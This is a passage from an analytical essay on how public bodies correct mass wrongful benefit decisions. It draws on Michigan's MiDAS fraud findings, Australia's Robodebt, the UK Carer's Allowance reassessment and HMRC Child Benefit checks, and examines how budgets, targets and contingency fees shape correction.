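2. Pause recovery of the debts, including deductions from wages and other benefits, and recall any debts from outside collectors.
3. Find everyone affected by searching for uses of the rule. A search that starts from complaints or open debts would miss people who quietly repaid in full.
4. Decide whether to reverse all the decisions at once or re-examine each one.
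5. Repay what the body took, including penalties, without making people apply for it.
6. Compensate people for losses that a refund doesn't cover, such as an eviction.
7. Correct the records, tell every other office that received the original finding, and make sure the refund doesn't set off a new detection.

Pausing recovery early makes the later steps less urgent, since people can wait for a corrected decision more easily if nobody is taking their money. Michigan was slow to do this. It stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, but a federal judge did not approve an agreement to halt collection from everyone accused in that period until January 2017 (Associated Press, 2017). The state could resume collecting from someone only after staff had reviewed the case, confirmed the finding and sent a new notice.

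### How MiDAS found fraud

MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, compared what claimants and employers had reported. In 40,195 of the re-examined cases, it turned a discrepancy into a fraud finding without staff involvement. According to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*, the state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that it had imposed large fines automatically. In the remaining 22,589 cases, the program started the process and then referred the case to an investigator.

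One source of error was that the agency divided each claimant's quarterly wages evenly across the weeks. Employers reported wages by quarter, but a claimant's entitlement for a given week depends on what they earned that week. Suppose a man earns $650 a week for eight weeks, loses his job, and claims unemployment benefit for the last five weeks of the quarter. He truthfully reports no earnings for those five weeks. His employer reports $5,200 for the quarter, which averages $400 over 13 weeks, so he appears to have hidden $400 in each week he claimed.

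Even a real discrepancy doesn't establish fraud, which requires intent, and the computer had no evidence about intent. People forget a shift, misunderstand a form or report their pay in the week they received it rather than the week they earned it.

### What the 93% error rate covers

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that it was wrong 93% of the time, comes from a 2016 review of some of the cases the computer had decided alone. Staff looked at 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to the Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, publicised the result and called on the state to review all the other cases, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported.

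The completed review gave lower rates:

| | Decided by computer alone | Referred to an investigator | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 | 62,784 |
| Fraud findings reversed | 85% | 44% | 70% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 | 44,100 |

If the 2016 cases are all among the 40,195, staff must have reversed only about 74% of the remaining computer-only cases. So the 93% figure was correct for one batch, but it overstates the error rate for all computer-only cases and is much too high for the whole programme.

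The figure is also about fraud, not about whether people were entitled to their benefits. In its final announcement the agency said that in most of the reversed cases the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. That claim is hard to square with the agency's own earlier account of the cases that had some staff involvement. By May 2017 staff had reviewed 14,454 of those and reversed 47.5%. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave these reasons:

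| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% |
| Staff reached the claimant and got new information | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the decision and nobody had considered it | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| A judge had sent the case back | 0.5% |

An agency can't tell from a quarterly wage total alone whether someone was overpaid in a given week. In these cases staff asked the employer for weekly wages and reversed the finding if the employer didn't provide them, which happened often. Some of those claimants may have been overpaid, but for many of them nobody can prove it or rule it out, which is reason enough to withdraw an accusation of fraud.

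The investigators' results are in some ways more worrying than the computer's, because an investigator who carefully follows a faulty rule will still reach the wrong answer. The comparison between 85% and 44% suggests that involving a person helped, although the cases that went to investigators may have been stronger to begin with. But a person was involved in every case in the second table, and nearly three-quarters of the reversals still came from averaged wages. Without the averaging cases, the reversal rate in that group would have been about 20% instead of 47.5%.

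The legislature dealt with both problems. The Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 4982* (2016), which took effect in 2017, prohibits the agency from basing a fraud finding solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer. An employee or agent must examine the facts and independently determine that the violation was intentional. The act also prohibits the agency from using prorated quarterly wages to reduce someone's benefits. For benefit years starting from May 2017, the agency needs the employer's weekly figures to establish fraud based on unreported earnings. The ban on averaging would probably have prevented more of the wrong findings in the investigators' cases than the requirement for human review.

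### Refunds and damages in Michigan

By August 2017 the agency was refunding $20.8 million. This averaged only about $470 per reversed case, because the agency had never collected anything from many of the people it accused. In the May figures, 13% of the reversed cases led to a refund, and the refunds averaged about $800.

Cancelling the fraud finding didn't always end the deductions. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) describes a woman named Christian whom the agency had cleared of fraud. Years later, it was taking nearly $300 from her benefits every two weeks towards a debt of almost $2,600. The agency may have withdrawn the accusation but kept an ordinary overpayment on her record, or it may have failed to update the record. Either way, she could not have known from a letter reversing the fraud finding whether she still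 owed money. A lawyer quoted in the article said her experience was not unusual.

People who wanted damages had to sue. Grant Bauserman and others had started a class action in 2015, and in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited it to people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015, so someone who had lost a tax refund to the same fault in 2014 got nothing. The parties agreed to settle for $20 million in October 2022, and the Court of Claims gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

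Of the 8,205 people who were still eligible, 3,206 (39%) filed a claim. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that the fund had grown to nearly $21 million with interest, with an estimated $6.6 million going to lawyers' fees and $13.2 million to claimants. Each claimant would receive about $2,700 for economic loss, and 969 would also receive an average of about $4,100 for hardships such as bankruptcy and eviction. One of the lawyers said that everyone eligible would get back more than the state had seized. That is a good result for the 3,206, but they waited more than eight years and are a small fraction of the 49,910 people in the agency's review.

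### How Robodebt produced debts

Australia made a very similar mistake on a larger scale. In the programme known as Robodebt (2015 to 2019), the benefit agency Centrelink compared people's declared income with their tax records. If the figures differed, it asked them to confirm or update their earnings, sometimes for periods long past.

Centrelink worked out entitlement by the fortnight. Where it had no evidence of when someone had earned their income, it could spread the tax office's figure evenly over time and treat the result as their fortnightly pay. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the second half. Over 26 fortnights her income averages A$1,000, so she appears to have concealed A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work. The more irregular someone's work was, the more misleading the average became,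 and people who move in and out of work are the most likely to claim.

A person could have settled the question by asking the student when she had earned the money. Robodebt operated with "little to no human oversight", according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*, and left claimants to produce the evidence. Those who couldn't find old payslips had no good way to challenge the average. Debt collectors pursued some of them, and the government took the tax refunds of others.

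The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) has separate categories for people whose debts Centrelink had recalculated using something better than averaged income. So Centrelink corrected individual debts while it continued to average other people's income. A recalculation replaces one person's average with her real pay without anyone having to consider whether averaging is lawful. A tribunal ruling can also correct only the one case if the agency doesn't challenge it, as in California. It took a ruling that averaging itself was unlawful to end Centrelink's programme.

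### The Royal Commission and two settlements

Katherine Prygodicz and others began a class action in 2019, and the government settled it the next year without a trial. TRT World reports that the settlement included more than A$720 million in refunds, A$400 million in dropped demands, and A$112 million in compensation for about 400,000 people, which averages only about A$280 each. The government refunded or dropped every debt in the class that was based on averaged income, whether or not the person could show what they had actually earned.

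A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, delivered its final report in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and linked it to at least three known suicides. LSJ's *Historic $475m Robodebt settlement to compensate victims for crude and cruel scheme* also quotes its finding that people "were traumatised on the off chance they might owe money".

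The commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which reported on 11 March 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four had not (NACC (2026)). One of the two was a senior manager in the department that ran the programme. He intentionally misled officials in another department while a Cabinet submission was being prepared in 2015, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*. Officials whose careers depend on a programme are badly placed to decide whether it needs a mass review, so someone outside it should be able to order one.

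The inquiry also uncovered evidence the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they settled. In 2024 Nathan Knox and David Mandell sought to reopen the settlement on that basis, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The Federal Court approved the agreement on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). That is less than a third of the 400,000 covered by the original settlement. Some of the rest may not have qualified, but others probably missed the notice or didn't want to go through it all again.

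Claimants can take a fixed payment or, if their losses are larger, ask for an individual assessment. The lawyers proposed a fixed payment of A$750 to A$1,750 for people who had paid money towards a debt based wholly on averaging, or who had paid more than a later recalculation showed they owed. People who had paid nothing, or no more than the recalculated debt, could get A$350 to A$1,000 if they could show that the averaged debt had harmed them. Under the proposed scheme, an individual assessment could bring up to A$20,000 for distress and inconvenience and, with medical evidence, up to A$50,000 for personal injury. Services Australia expects fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*, updated 21 October 2026).

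Offering both seems sensible because someone who was merely annoyed can take a modest sum within months, while someone who had a breakdown isn't limited to A$1,750. But the worst-affected people still wait the longest and have the most to prove.

On top of the compensation, the government will pay up to A$60 million to run the scheme, or about A$480 for each person who registered, which is more than some of the smaller fixed payments might be. The lawyers also planned to ask the court to award A$71 million of the compensation to the company that funded the lawsuit. A government that compensated people properly at the outset would avoid much of these costs.

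Compensation can also cause problems with other benefits. The payments will not count as income for people on income support, but Services Australia tells recipients to keep reporting changes in their bank balances and assets. Carol's case began with this kind of money in a bank account. In Britain, DWP changed the rules in July 2026 so that refunds of Carer's Allowance would not affect entitlement to Universal Credit, Pension Credit or Housing Benefit, according to its *Views sought to transform benefit paid to carers* (2026). Staff will still need to record on each carer's file that the refund is to be disregarded.

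### The Carer's Allowance reassessment

In the British carers' cases, DWP often failed to average earnings when it should have, the opposite of the mistake made in Michigan and Australia. Suppose the weekly limit was £151 and a carer earned £100 a week for three weeks and £250 in the fourth, an average of £137.50. If the law allowed averaging over those four weeks, she was entitled to the allowance throughout, but a caseworker who looked only at the fourth week would record an overpayment.

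DWP told carers on its website that their earnings might be averaged, but its staff told Sayce that this almost never happened. Carers who relied on the website could run up debts without any reason to suspect it.

In April 2026 DWP began reassessing more than 200,000 cases, including those of people who have already repaid everything. According to DWP's *Unpaid carers impacted by unclear guidance to have debts cancelled*, the faulty guidance on irregular earnings was in place from April 2015 to September 2025. The department expects to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of around 25,000 carers, or about one case in eight. Wilson reports in *Unpaid carers' benefit debts could be written off* that the Treasury has set aside £75 million, an average of £3,000 for each of those carers if none of it pays for staff.

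The best feature of the exercise is that carers don't have to apply. Michigan's settlement required people to claim, and 61% of those eligible didn't. If carers had to apply and the same share didn't, about 15,000 of the 25,000 would not get their correction.

On 19 October 2026 the minister responsible, Sir Stephen Timms, told MPs that DWP had all the information it needed in the vast majority of cases and would contact carers if it needed more. His answer, published by UK Parliament, concerned how DWP was communicating with carers still waiting, and did not include a figure for cases completed. A monthly count of cases opened, completed and changed would let carers judge how long they might wait and let MPs check whether the results matched the estimate of one in eight.

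Even a full file can lead to a wrong answer. Sayce found that the rules on deducting work expenses from earnings were also unclear and that staff had applied them inconsistently. DWP's announcement covers only averaging. If a carer's earnings were under the limit after expenses, but she never knew she could claim them, DWP may reassess her case and confirm the same wrong debt. It would take little extra effort to send each carer the calculation and ask whether anything is missing before closing the case.

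DWP also has to check each carer's Universal Credit. If it paid her extra Universal Credit after finding the original overpayment, a full refund would pay her twice for the same weeks.

### Reversing by class or by case

Robodebt's refunds went to everyone with an averaged debt, while Michigan and DWP chose to look at each case. Each method has a different cost:

| | Reverse the whole class | Review each case |
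|---|---|---|
| Speed | Quick once the list of people is complete | Months or years |
| Main cost | Valid debts that the body gives up | Staff time, and harm to people who wait |
| Accuracy | Clears everyone wrongly accused, and some who did owe money | Depends on the reviewers and on what evidence survives |
| Burden on people affected | Almost none | Almost none if the files are complete, otherwise a search for old documents |

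The choice depends mainly on how many of the decisions are wrong. Let q be the share that are wrong, L the average value of a valid debt, c the cost of reviewing a case, and D the harm that waiting does to a person whose decision was wrong. Reversing the whole class gives up (1 − q)L per case, while individual review costs c + qD. Reversing the class is therefore better when

(1 − q)L < c + qD

Suppose a valid debt is worth £1,000 and a review costs £50. If 85% of the decisions are wrong, as in Michigan's computer-only cases, reversing them all is better than reviewing each one if waiting for a review does more than about £120 of harm to each wrongly accused person. An unresolved accusation of fraud very likely does more harm than that. If only one in eight is wrong, as DWP estimates for carers, the threshold rises to £6,600. On these numbers, Michigan should have reversed all its computer-only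 findings without reviewing each one, and DWP is right to look at each case.

DWP's review should also be affordable. If each case takes an hour, 130 caseworkers could review all 200,000 in about a year. Cancelling every debt instead would give up perhaps £175 million in valid debts. Pausing recovery would further strengthen the case for individual review because it reduces D.

The calculation counts a debt as valid if the person was in fact overpaid, but a court may be stricter. If an agency had no lawful basis for its decision, it may have to withdraw the decision and start again, even if a proper investigation would have found the same debt. Reversing the whole class of decisions is also the only realistic option when the evidence no longer exists.

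An agency usually doesn't know q when it discovers the fault, but it can quickly estimate it from a random sample. If staff re-examined 400 randomly chosen cases and found 85% wrong, the true share would almost certainly be between about 80% and 89%, which is precise enough to choose a method. The sample has to be random because the first cases reviewed may not be typical. Michigan's first 22,427 reviews suggested an error rate of 93%, but the rate among later cases was considerably lower.

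An agency can also handle different parts of a decision separately. Michigan could have cancelled every computer-made fraud finding and penalty at once, since no one had considered intent, and then investigated whether there was an ordinary overpayment. The accusations of dishonesty would have ended within weeks, and the state would have kept its right to recover any money it could show people owed.

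An agency that reviews case by case should say in advance how it will decide cases where evidence is missing. Michigan decided for the claimant if the employer wouldn't supply weekly wage figures. DWP's cases go back to 2015, and a carer is unlikely to have kept eleven-year-old payslips. It would be unfair to uphold her debt for lack of payslips when the department took a decade to notice its own mistake.

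Michigan's January 2017 agreement gave people some protection from a slow review, because any delay cost the state money and spared the claimant. An agency could go further by setting a deadline, as it could for held payments, and cancelling any decision it hasn't confirmed within, say, 18 months. Some people would escape a valid debt, but the agency could keep the number small by hiring enough reviewers.

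## How budgets, targets and fees affect correction

A public body that hires enough reviewers to correct its mistakes pays their wages, but most of the benefit goes to others. Claimants get their money sooner, tribunals hear fewer appeals and the Treasury loses less to wrong payments. A manager can therefore cut a post worth several times its cost, and the cut can still look prudent in the body's own accounts.

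### Who pays for a mistake

If DWP wrongly ends Carol's award because of a false positive, she loses income and spends hours finding bank statements. DWP pays the caseworker who looks at her claim again. If she appeals, the Ministry of Justice pays for the tribunal.

The Treasury bears the cost when DWP misses someone who has too much in savings, at least until DWP finds the overpayment and asks for the money back. According to the National Audit Office, DWP recorded £1.35 billion of new Universal Credit overpayments in 2024-25, about a fifth of the £6.35 billion it estimates it overpaid that year.

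Salaries and benefits come out of separate budgets, which Parliament votes on separately, as DWP's *Main Estimate 2024-25 Select Committee Memorandum* explains. Under HM Treasury's rules for 2025-26, *Consolidated budgeting guidance* (2025), running costs count towards a Departmental Expenditure Limit (DEL), which a department may not exceed. Most welfare spending is Annually Managed Expenditure (AME), which can rise and fall with the number of people who claim.

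A department may not move money from AME to DEL. If DWP saves £100,000 in wrong payments, it can't spend the money on two more caseworkers. There is a good reason for this, since a department could otherwise hire people on the strength of savings that never arrived. But it means that a useful post can look like a pure cost. Suppose a caseworker does upfront checks for a year, with these invented results:

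| Effect of the post | Value | Whose money |
|---|---|---|
| 500 eligible people avoid £300 of harm each | £150,000 | Claimants' |
| Wrong payments stop | £60,000 | The benefit budget (AME) |
| 40 people don't need to appeal, at £500 a case | £20,000 | The Ministry of Justice's |
| Salary and overheads | −£45,000 | DWP's running costs (DEL) |

The post is worth £185,000 more than it costs, but only the last line appears in DWP's running costs. Even if DWP also counted the benefit savings, the return would be £1.33 for each pound spent.

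The Treasury's rules are meant to stop departments from passing costs to each other. A department that proposes a new policy must estimate the cost to other departments and local authorities, and normally pays it unless they agree otherwise. If DWP expected a new check to produce 10,000 extra appeals, it should expect to pay for them. But a body can produce just as many appeals by letting its existing reviews get worse, which isn't a new policy.

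HM Treasury also assumes that a department will cut its DEL spending to compensate if its action or inaction pushes up AME. This gives DWP a reason, in principle, to catch overpayments, but someone would have to show that spending rose because of DWP's inaction and not because more people needed help. None of these rules makes DWP pay for Carol's lost weeks, because they deal with public spending and she is a private individual.

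### Extra staff in return for savings

Governments have long looked for a way around the divide between the budget for benefits (annually managed expenditure, or AME) and the budget for employment programmes (departmental expenditure limits, or DEL). In a 2007 report, the former investment banker David Freud recommended using the money saved on benefits to pay companies to get people back to work. A later white paper, quoted by Personnel Today, adopted the idea and called it "AME-DEL".

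DWP now has a similar arrangement for its fraud and error work, except that most of the money pays for its own activities. The government has awarded it £6.7 billion for this work over the nine years to 2028-29, on the understanding that it will reduce benefit spending. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent public finance forecaster, includes the expected reductions in its forecasts, so the government has to make up the shortfall if DWP saves less than expected.

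The two accounts of how the latest extension was funded seem to conflict. PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025) reported that the extension of Targeted Case Reviews and new reviews of Pension Credit appeared to have no new funding and would be paid for through savings. Sir Peter Schofield, then DWP's permanent secretary, told MPs in evidence published by UK Parliament that the Budget had provided additional funding for both. Both accounts may describe the same arrangement, in which the Treasury provides more money for staff because it expects to spend less on benefits.

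Funding staff from the benefit spending they save is sensible for those who find overpayments. It doesn't work for those who restore wrongly stopped awards, because their success increases benefit spending, so a body that wants such staff has to fund them for another reason. A caseworker who gets £200,000 back to eligible people in a year has done what the benefit system is for, but has also raised annually managed expenditure (AME) by £200,000.

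### HMRC's return of 14 to 1

HMRC estimated the return on investment from its Child Benefit travel checks at about 14:1, dividing expected savings of £389 million over five years by a cost of £28 million. In fraud work, this return is the amount of fraud and error prevented for each pound spent on counter-fraud activity. The Cabinet Office and the Treasury usually expect at least 3:1.

Some of the £389 million comes from smaller Child Benefit checks. HMRC estimated that the travel checks alone would save £366 million by finding about 75,000 ineligible claims, or nearly £4,900 per claim. It based this estimate on the pilot, before the trouble with the rollout.

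HMRC estimates savings of £60 million from the first rollout, less than half the £128 million it had expected from the first year. The shortfall arose because it found around 9,500 ineligible claims instead of the expected 20,475. The saving per claim was almost exactly as planned, at about £6,300. That is about three years of Child Benefit for an average family, which receives a little over £2,000 a year.

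The £60 million could still fall, because the 9,500 claims seem to include the 507 findings that HMRC has reopened. Reversing all 507 would reduce the savings by about £3.2 million. An eligible parent's claim would also count as a saving if the parent never replied, until someone discovered the mistake.

The cost figures have larger gaps. HMRC has not yet produced revised running costs or the cost of correcting problems with the rollout. The correction work included a dedicated telephone team and payroll checks on thousands of open cases. The definition of the return also excludes claimants' losses.

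HMRC paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, about £63 each. That total equals 23p for each of the 14,156 people whose payments it wrongly suspended. If the harm averaged £500 per person, the total harm would be £7.1 million, more than 2,000 times what HMRC paid.

The return looks different if the cost includes the harm to eligible families. At the pilot's rate, HMRC would wrongly suspend about 47,000 families while finding 75,000 ineligible claims. At the first rollout's rate, it would suspend about 118,000. The cost per family below is invented:

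| Harm per wrongly suspended family | Return at the pilot's rate | Return at the rollout's rate |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| £100 | 11.9 | 9.8 |
| £500 | 7.6 | 4.5 |
| £1,000 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| £2,000 | 3.2 | 1.5 |

If HMRC's savings figures are right, the programme does more good than harm even at the rollout's rate, unless the average family loses more than about £3,000. Most families lost much less than that in delayed payments, and they got the payments back.

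HMRC can also fairly argue that the alternative, asking every family to confirm its eligibility from time to time, would take up families' time, although a form is less frightening than a stopped payment. If each of 6.9 million families spent ten minutes on the form, the total would be 1.15 million hours, equivalent to nearly ten hours for each of the 118,000 families.

The ratio doesn't justify running the programme without its safeguards. Suppose the payroll check costs £10 per match. Dropping it would save about £2 million over five years and raise HMRC's return from 13.9 to 15.0. At the rollout's rate, dropping the check would also lead to about 44,000 more wrongful suspensions, which at £500 each would cost families £22 million. HMRC dropped the check because it lacked experienced staff, and there is no sign that it was trying to improve the ratio, but anyone who judged the programme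 by its return would have seen an improvement.

The ratio of savings to costs also depends on how the harm is counted. At £500 a family and the rollout's rate, the harm is £59 million. Adding this to the costs gives a return of 4.5:1, while subtracting it from the savings gives 11.8:1. The net gain is £302 million either way, which makes it the better basis for comparing two versions of a programme.

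### What the 3:1 minimum allows

A minimum return of 3:1 leaves some room for uncounted costs. A programme that costs £10 million and saves £30 million can do up to £20 million of uncounted harm before it becomes a net loss. But that room depends on how much the body spends, not on how many eligible people the programme affects. The same minimum applies to a check that staff can complete from existing files and to one that stops thousands of payments.

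A programme can also pass or fail depending on which savings are counted. DWP put the savings from the first 1.15 million Targeted Case Reviews at £1,168 million, while the National Audit Office gives £581 million for the same reviews. The larger figure probably includes payments that DWP expected to avoid after March 2025. The reviews cost about £358 million, so the return is 3.3:1 on DWP's figure and 1.6:1 on the National Audit Office's. Neither ratio accounts for the time that people with correct claims spent on the reviews.

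Counting future savings is reasonable, since an undetected error could last for years. The body should publish how long it assumes an error would have continued, and later check a sample of cases to see whether the claimants would have stayed on the benefit.

### Savings targets and the overpayment rate

DWP announced its first annual target for fraud and error savings, £1.3 billion for 2023-24, in *Government sets new fraud and error target to save £1.3bn*. It saved an estimated £1.35 billion that year and £2.0 billion in 2024-25, when the target was £1.7 billion. DWP measures the success of this work mainly by estimated savings in Annually Managed Expenditure.

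The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) first expected Targeted Case Review to save £2 billion by 2026-27. By May 2025 it was aiming for £13.6 billion by March 2030, and a later answer published by UK Parliament gives £17.3 billion by March 2031. In October 2026 DWP told UK Parliament that its commitments since the autumn 2024 Budget came to £14.6 billion of gross savings across all its fraud, error and debt work.

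Savings totals can improve while the experience of eligible people gets worse. By March 2025 Targeted Case Review had saved 11% more than DWP expected, so it would have looked successful to a manager who checked only the savings, even though its latest hit rate was below expectations.

Finding underpayments also adds little to the savings totals. Targeted Case Reviews cover both underpayments and overpayments, and one of DWP's smaller commitments, worth £0.2 billion, is to act on data alerts about both. But correcting an underpayment increases benefit spending, so an agent with time for one more case would help the savings target more by choosing a probable overpayment.

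The Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*, a statement by the MPs who scrutinise government spending, puts underpayments caused by official mistakes at £1.2 billion in 2024-25. People missed out on about £3.7 billion more because they hadn't reported a change in their circumstances, such as a worsening disability. Together, the two amounts equal about half of the £9.5 billion that DWP overpaid.

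The Public Accounts Committee also found that DWP's work on the causes of error had concentrated on claimants' mistakes and neglected those of officials. The savings targets cannot fully explain this neglect, because officials' mistakes also led to £1.0 billion of overpayments, and preventing those would have counted towards the targets.

DWP's other ambition is to cut the overpayment rate, the share of benefit spending that goes to people who aren't entitled to it. This has a different weakness, because the rate doesn't count eligible people who wrongly lose their awards. Suppose an office pays 1,000 equal awards, of which 100 are wrong, so its overpayment rate is 10%. It ends 100 doubtful awards, of which 25 were wrong. It now pays 900 awards, of which 75 are wrong, so its rate has fallen to 8.3% even though 75 eligible people have lost their money.

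The same would happen whenever the doubtful awards had a higher error rate than average, even if most were correct. If a government tied money to such a rate, an office under pressure could improve its finances by demanding more documents and ending the awards of people who didn't send them. To prevent this, the government would have to count wrongful refusals and terminations too, and give them equal weight.

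It is harder to establish whether such measures have changed decisions. The best evidence comes from HMRC, which tracked the losses it prevented but had no targets for claimants' experience. Its internal auditors concluded that the Child Benefit exercise had focused on detecting fraud and had not sufficiently considered claimants. Their conclusion links HMRC's priorities to its choices, although weak governance and the shortage of staff also played a part.

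### DWP's 80% measure for reconsiderations

A target for upholding decisions sounds much worse than a savings target, and DWP reported having one in May 2017. Its reply to a freedom of information request listed two key measures for reconsiderations: staff were to clear 90% of them within a target time, and "80% of the original decisions are to be upheld". Welfare rights advisers discussed the reply in *KPI's for mandatory reconsideration*, a thread on their forum Rightsnet. One suggested that it might explain why so many decisions came back apparently unexamined.

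DWP upheld 87.5% of the decisions in 2016-17, according to the press article *Outrageous interference with rule of law* (2017). The title comes from the reaction of Sir Henry Brooke, a former judge. If managers had told staff to uphold at least 80%, the instruction was outrageous, because staff could then have changed no more than a fifth of decisions, however many were wrong.

DWP denied that this had happened. A spokesman told The Independent that DWP used the measure only to assess the accuracy of the original decisions (*Department for Work and Pensions 'has outrageous target' to reject 80%*). UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2017) records a ministerial answer that DWP did not give the measure to decision makers. In December the minister Sarah Newton told Parliament that there had never been a target, only an internal measure that could reveal poor initial decisions.

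The explanation is plausible, but the uphold rate was badly suited to that purpose. If reviewers change 125 of 1,000 decisions, the rate is 87.5% whether the original caseworkers made 125 mistakes and the reviewers found them all, or made 375 and the reviewers found a third. DWP also said that claimants had supplied new evidence in the vast majority of successful reconsiderations. If so, the rate depended largely on what claimants sent in and was a poor measure of the original caseworkers' work.

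The Work and Pensions Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises DWP, heard of "pressure to turn out numbers" and of reconsiderations that "rubber stamp" the first decision. Disability Rights UK's *Victory for claimants as Government agrees to reform PIP & ESA process* reports that DWP then agreed to drop the measure for two disability benefits.

This is evidence of poor reconsiderations, but it doesn't establish that the 80% measure caused them. Staff upheld well over 80% of decisions, so even if they had known about the measure, they could have changed more decisions and still met it. The other measure, which required nine in ten cases to be finished on time, is a more likely source of pressure, because a caseworker can save time by agreeing with whoever looked at the file first. It attracted much less outrage, probably because a target for speed sounds like good service.

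### When findings bring in money

The incentive is more direct when an agency keeps the money from its findings. Michigan put penalties from its unemployment system into a special fund, which grew from $3.1 million to $155 million over a period that included the MiDAS accusations. If the penalty for fraud is several times the overpayment, an agency gains far more from finding fraud than from finding an honest error of the same amount.

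The fund's growth is not evidence that officials accused people in order to fill it. The agency's mass review led to refunds of $20.8 million, about 14% of the growth, so most of the money probably came from findings that staff did not reverse. In many of the wrong cases, a computer made the finding, so the incentive could not have swayed a caseworker. It could have influenced the managers who designed the system or kept it running, because a growing fund gives them little reason to ask why fraud findings have suddenly increased. Showing that it did would require evidence such as an email in which a manager rejected a safeguard because it would cost the fund money.

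In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded that they repay large sums. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The authority's fraud work reportedly had to pay for itself, which creates a stronger incentive to find fraud than a fund that simply grows with recoveries. A team that costs €1 million a year and recovers an average of €10,000 per family needs 100 findings a year to cover its costs, regardless of how many families have done anything wrong. If it has only 60 good cases, it has to get the other 40 findings from weaker cases or risk being closed.

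Other causes could have produced much of the harm. Officials and courts interpreted the law so strictly that a family could have to repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake. That would have ruined families even if the fraud team had had a guaranteed budget. But the need to recover costs would have made it harder for anyone inside the authority to argue for leniency, since every family excused from repayment would have left the team further from its target.

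Contractors can face a similar incentive. A body that hires a company to review cases can pay it by the hour, by the case, or by the amount of money it identifies. The last method, called a contingency fee, is attractive because the body pays nothing for fruitless work, but the company earns as much from a wrong finding that looks right as from a correct one.

The usual remedy is clawback, in which the company returns its fee if someone overturns the finding. Suppose the company earns 10% of each £5,000 finding, or £500. If people successfully challenge only one wrong finding in ten, the company keeps an average of £450 per wrong finding, so it profits from reporting mistakes as long as each case costs it less than that.

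To remove the gain, the body has to charge the company for getting it wrong. Let F be the fee, r the share of wrong findings that someone overturns, and P an extra penalty for each one. Ignoring the cost of the company's work, a wrong finding earns it F with probability 1 − r and costs it P with probability r. It stops being profitable when

rP > (1 − r)F

If the fee were £500 and one in ten wrong findings were overturned, the penalty would have to exceed £4,500. If the body also checked findings at random, so that half of the wrong ones came to light, a penalty of just over £500 would be enough. Without random checks, a company could protect its fees by making its findings harder to challenge.

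### Better incentives for correction

The simplest way to make a public body bear the cost of its wrong decisions is to charge it whenever it loses an appeal. If each wrong decision does £500 of harm but only one in ten leads to a successful appeal, a £500 charge would cover a tenth of the harm. Covering all of it would take a charge of £5,000, which would tempt some managers to discourage appeals or fight cases they should concede.

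The charge should therefore be lower when the body corrects itself early. The body might pay nothing if it changes a decision at reconsideration, £1,000 if it concedes an appeal within a month, and the full amount if it waits until just before the hearing. These charges would give DWP a reason to review disability appeals properly before claimants have waited for months, and would pay for some of the tribunal's time. But a body with a fixed budget might cover the bill by cutting the caseworkers who prevent appeals, so the Treasury would have to check where the money came from.

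Counting wrongful denials and terminations is less forceful but more widely useful. The body could estimate them by rechecking a random sample and publish the result beside its overpayment rate. The invented office whose overpayment rate fell to 8.3% would then also have to report the 75 eligible people who had lost their awards. Sampling costs money and takes up claimants' time, and it won't by itself make a manager care about the result. But it makes sense to start with counting, because any charge or target needs an honest count.

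Ring-fencing money for corrections would protect correction staff, because Treasury rules generally prevent a government department from moving money out of a ring-fence. The department couldn't transfer those staff to fraud work whenever a savings target looked difficult. DWP is due to receive £3.5 billion of its dedicated fraud and error funding in the three years from 2026-27. If the government reserved 5% of that for correcting wrong detections and decisions, DWP would have about £58 million a year, enough for more than 1,100 caseworkers at £50,000 each.

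Ring-fenced staff might have too little to do after a year with few errors, and other teams might become careless because someone else corrects their mistakes. The correction team should therefore be able to send cases back to the people who caused the errors and report on the causes. Its funding should not depend on how much money it saves or pays out, because that would replace one bad incentive with another.

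A target for reinstating payments is probably the quickest remedy to introduce, since it needs only the dates when each payment stopped and restarted. The target could be to restart 90% of wrongly stopped payments within ten working days of their being stopped. Counting only from the day a claimant proves her eligibility would leave out the weeks she spent trying to get through on the phone.

A target for restarting wrongly stopped payments within a set number of days would encourage a body to check its own records before stopping a payment, since avoiding a wrongful stop also avoids a late restart. It could also tempt staff to neglect people who had already waited past the deadline, because helping them would no longer help meet the target. The body should therefore also report the longest waits, including those of people still waiting. These figures would still miss an eligible person whose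 award ended through an undetected mistake, because she would have no reinstatement date. Only the random recheck would find her.

The body can measure this without waiting for new funding. The Treasury expects bids for new programmes to include an evaluation plan, with an agreed measure of success and preferably a pilot. HMRC could have promised in its bid a maximum number of wrongful suspensions and a maximum wait for reinstatement, alongside the savings. Its managers would have had to explain in autumn 2025 why they were missing two of their three targets.
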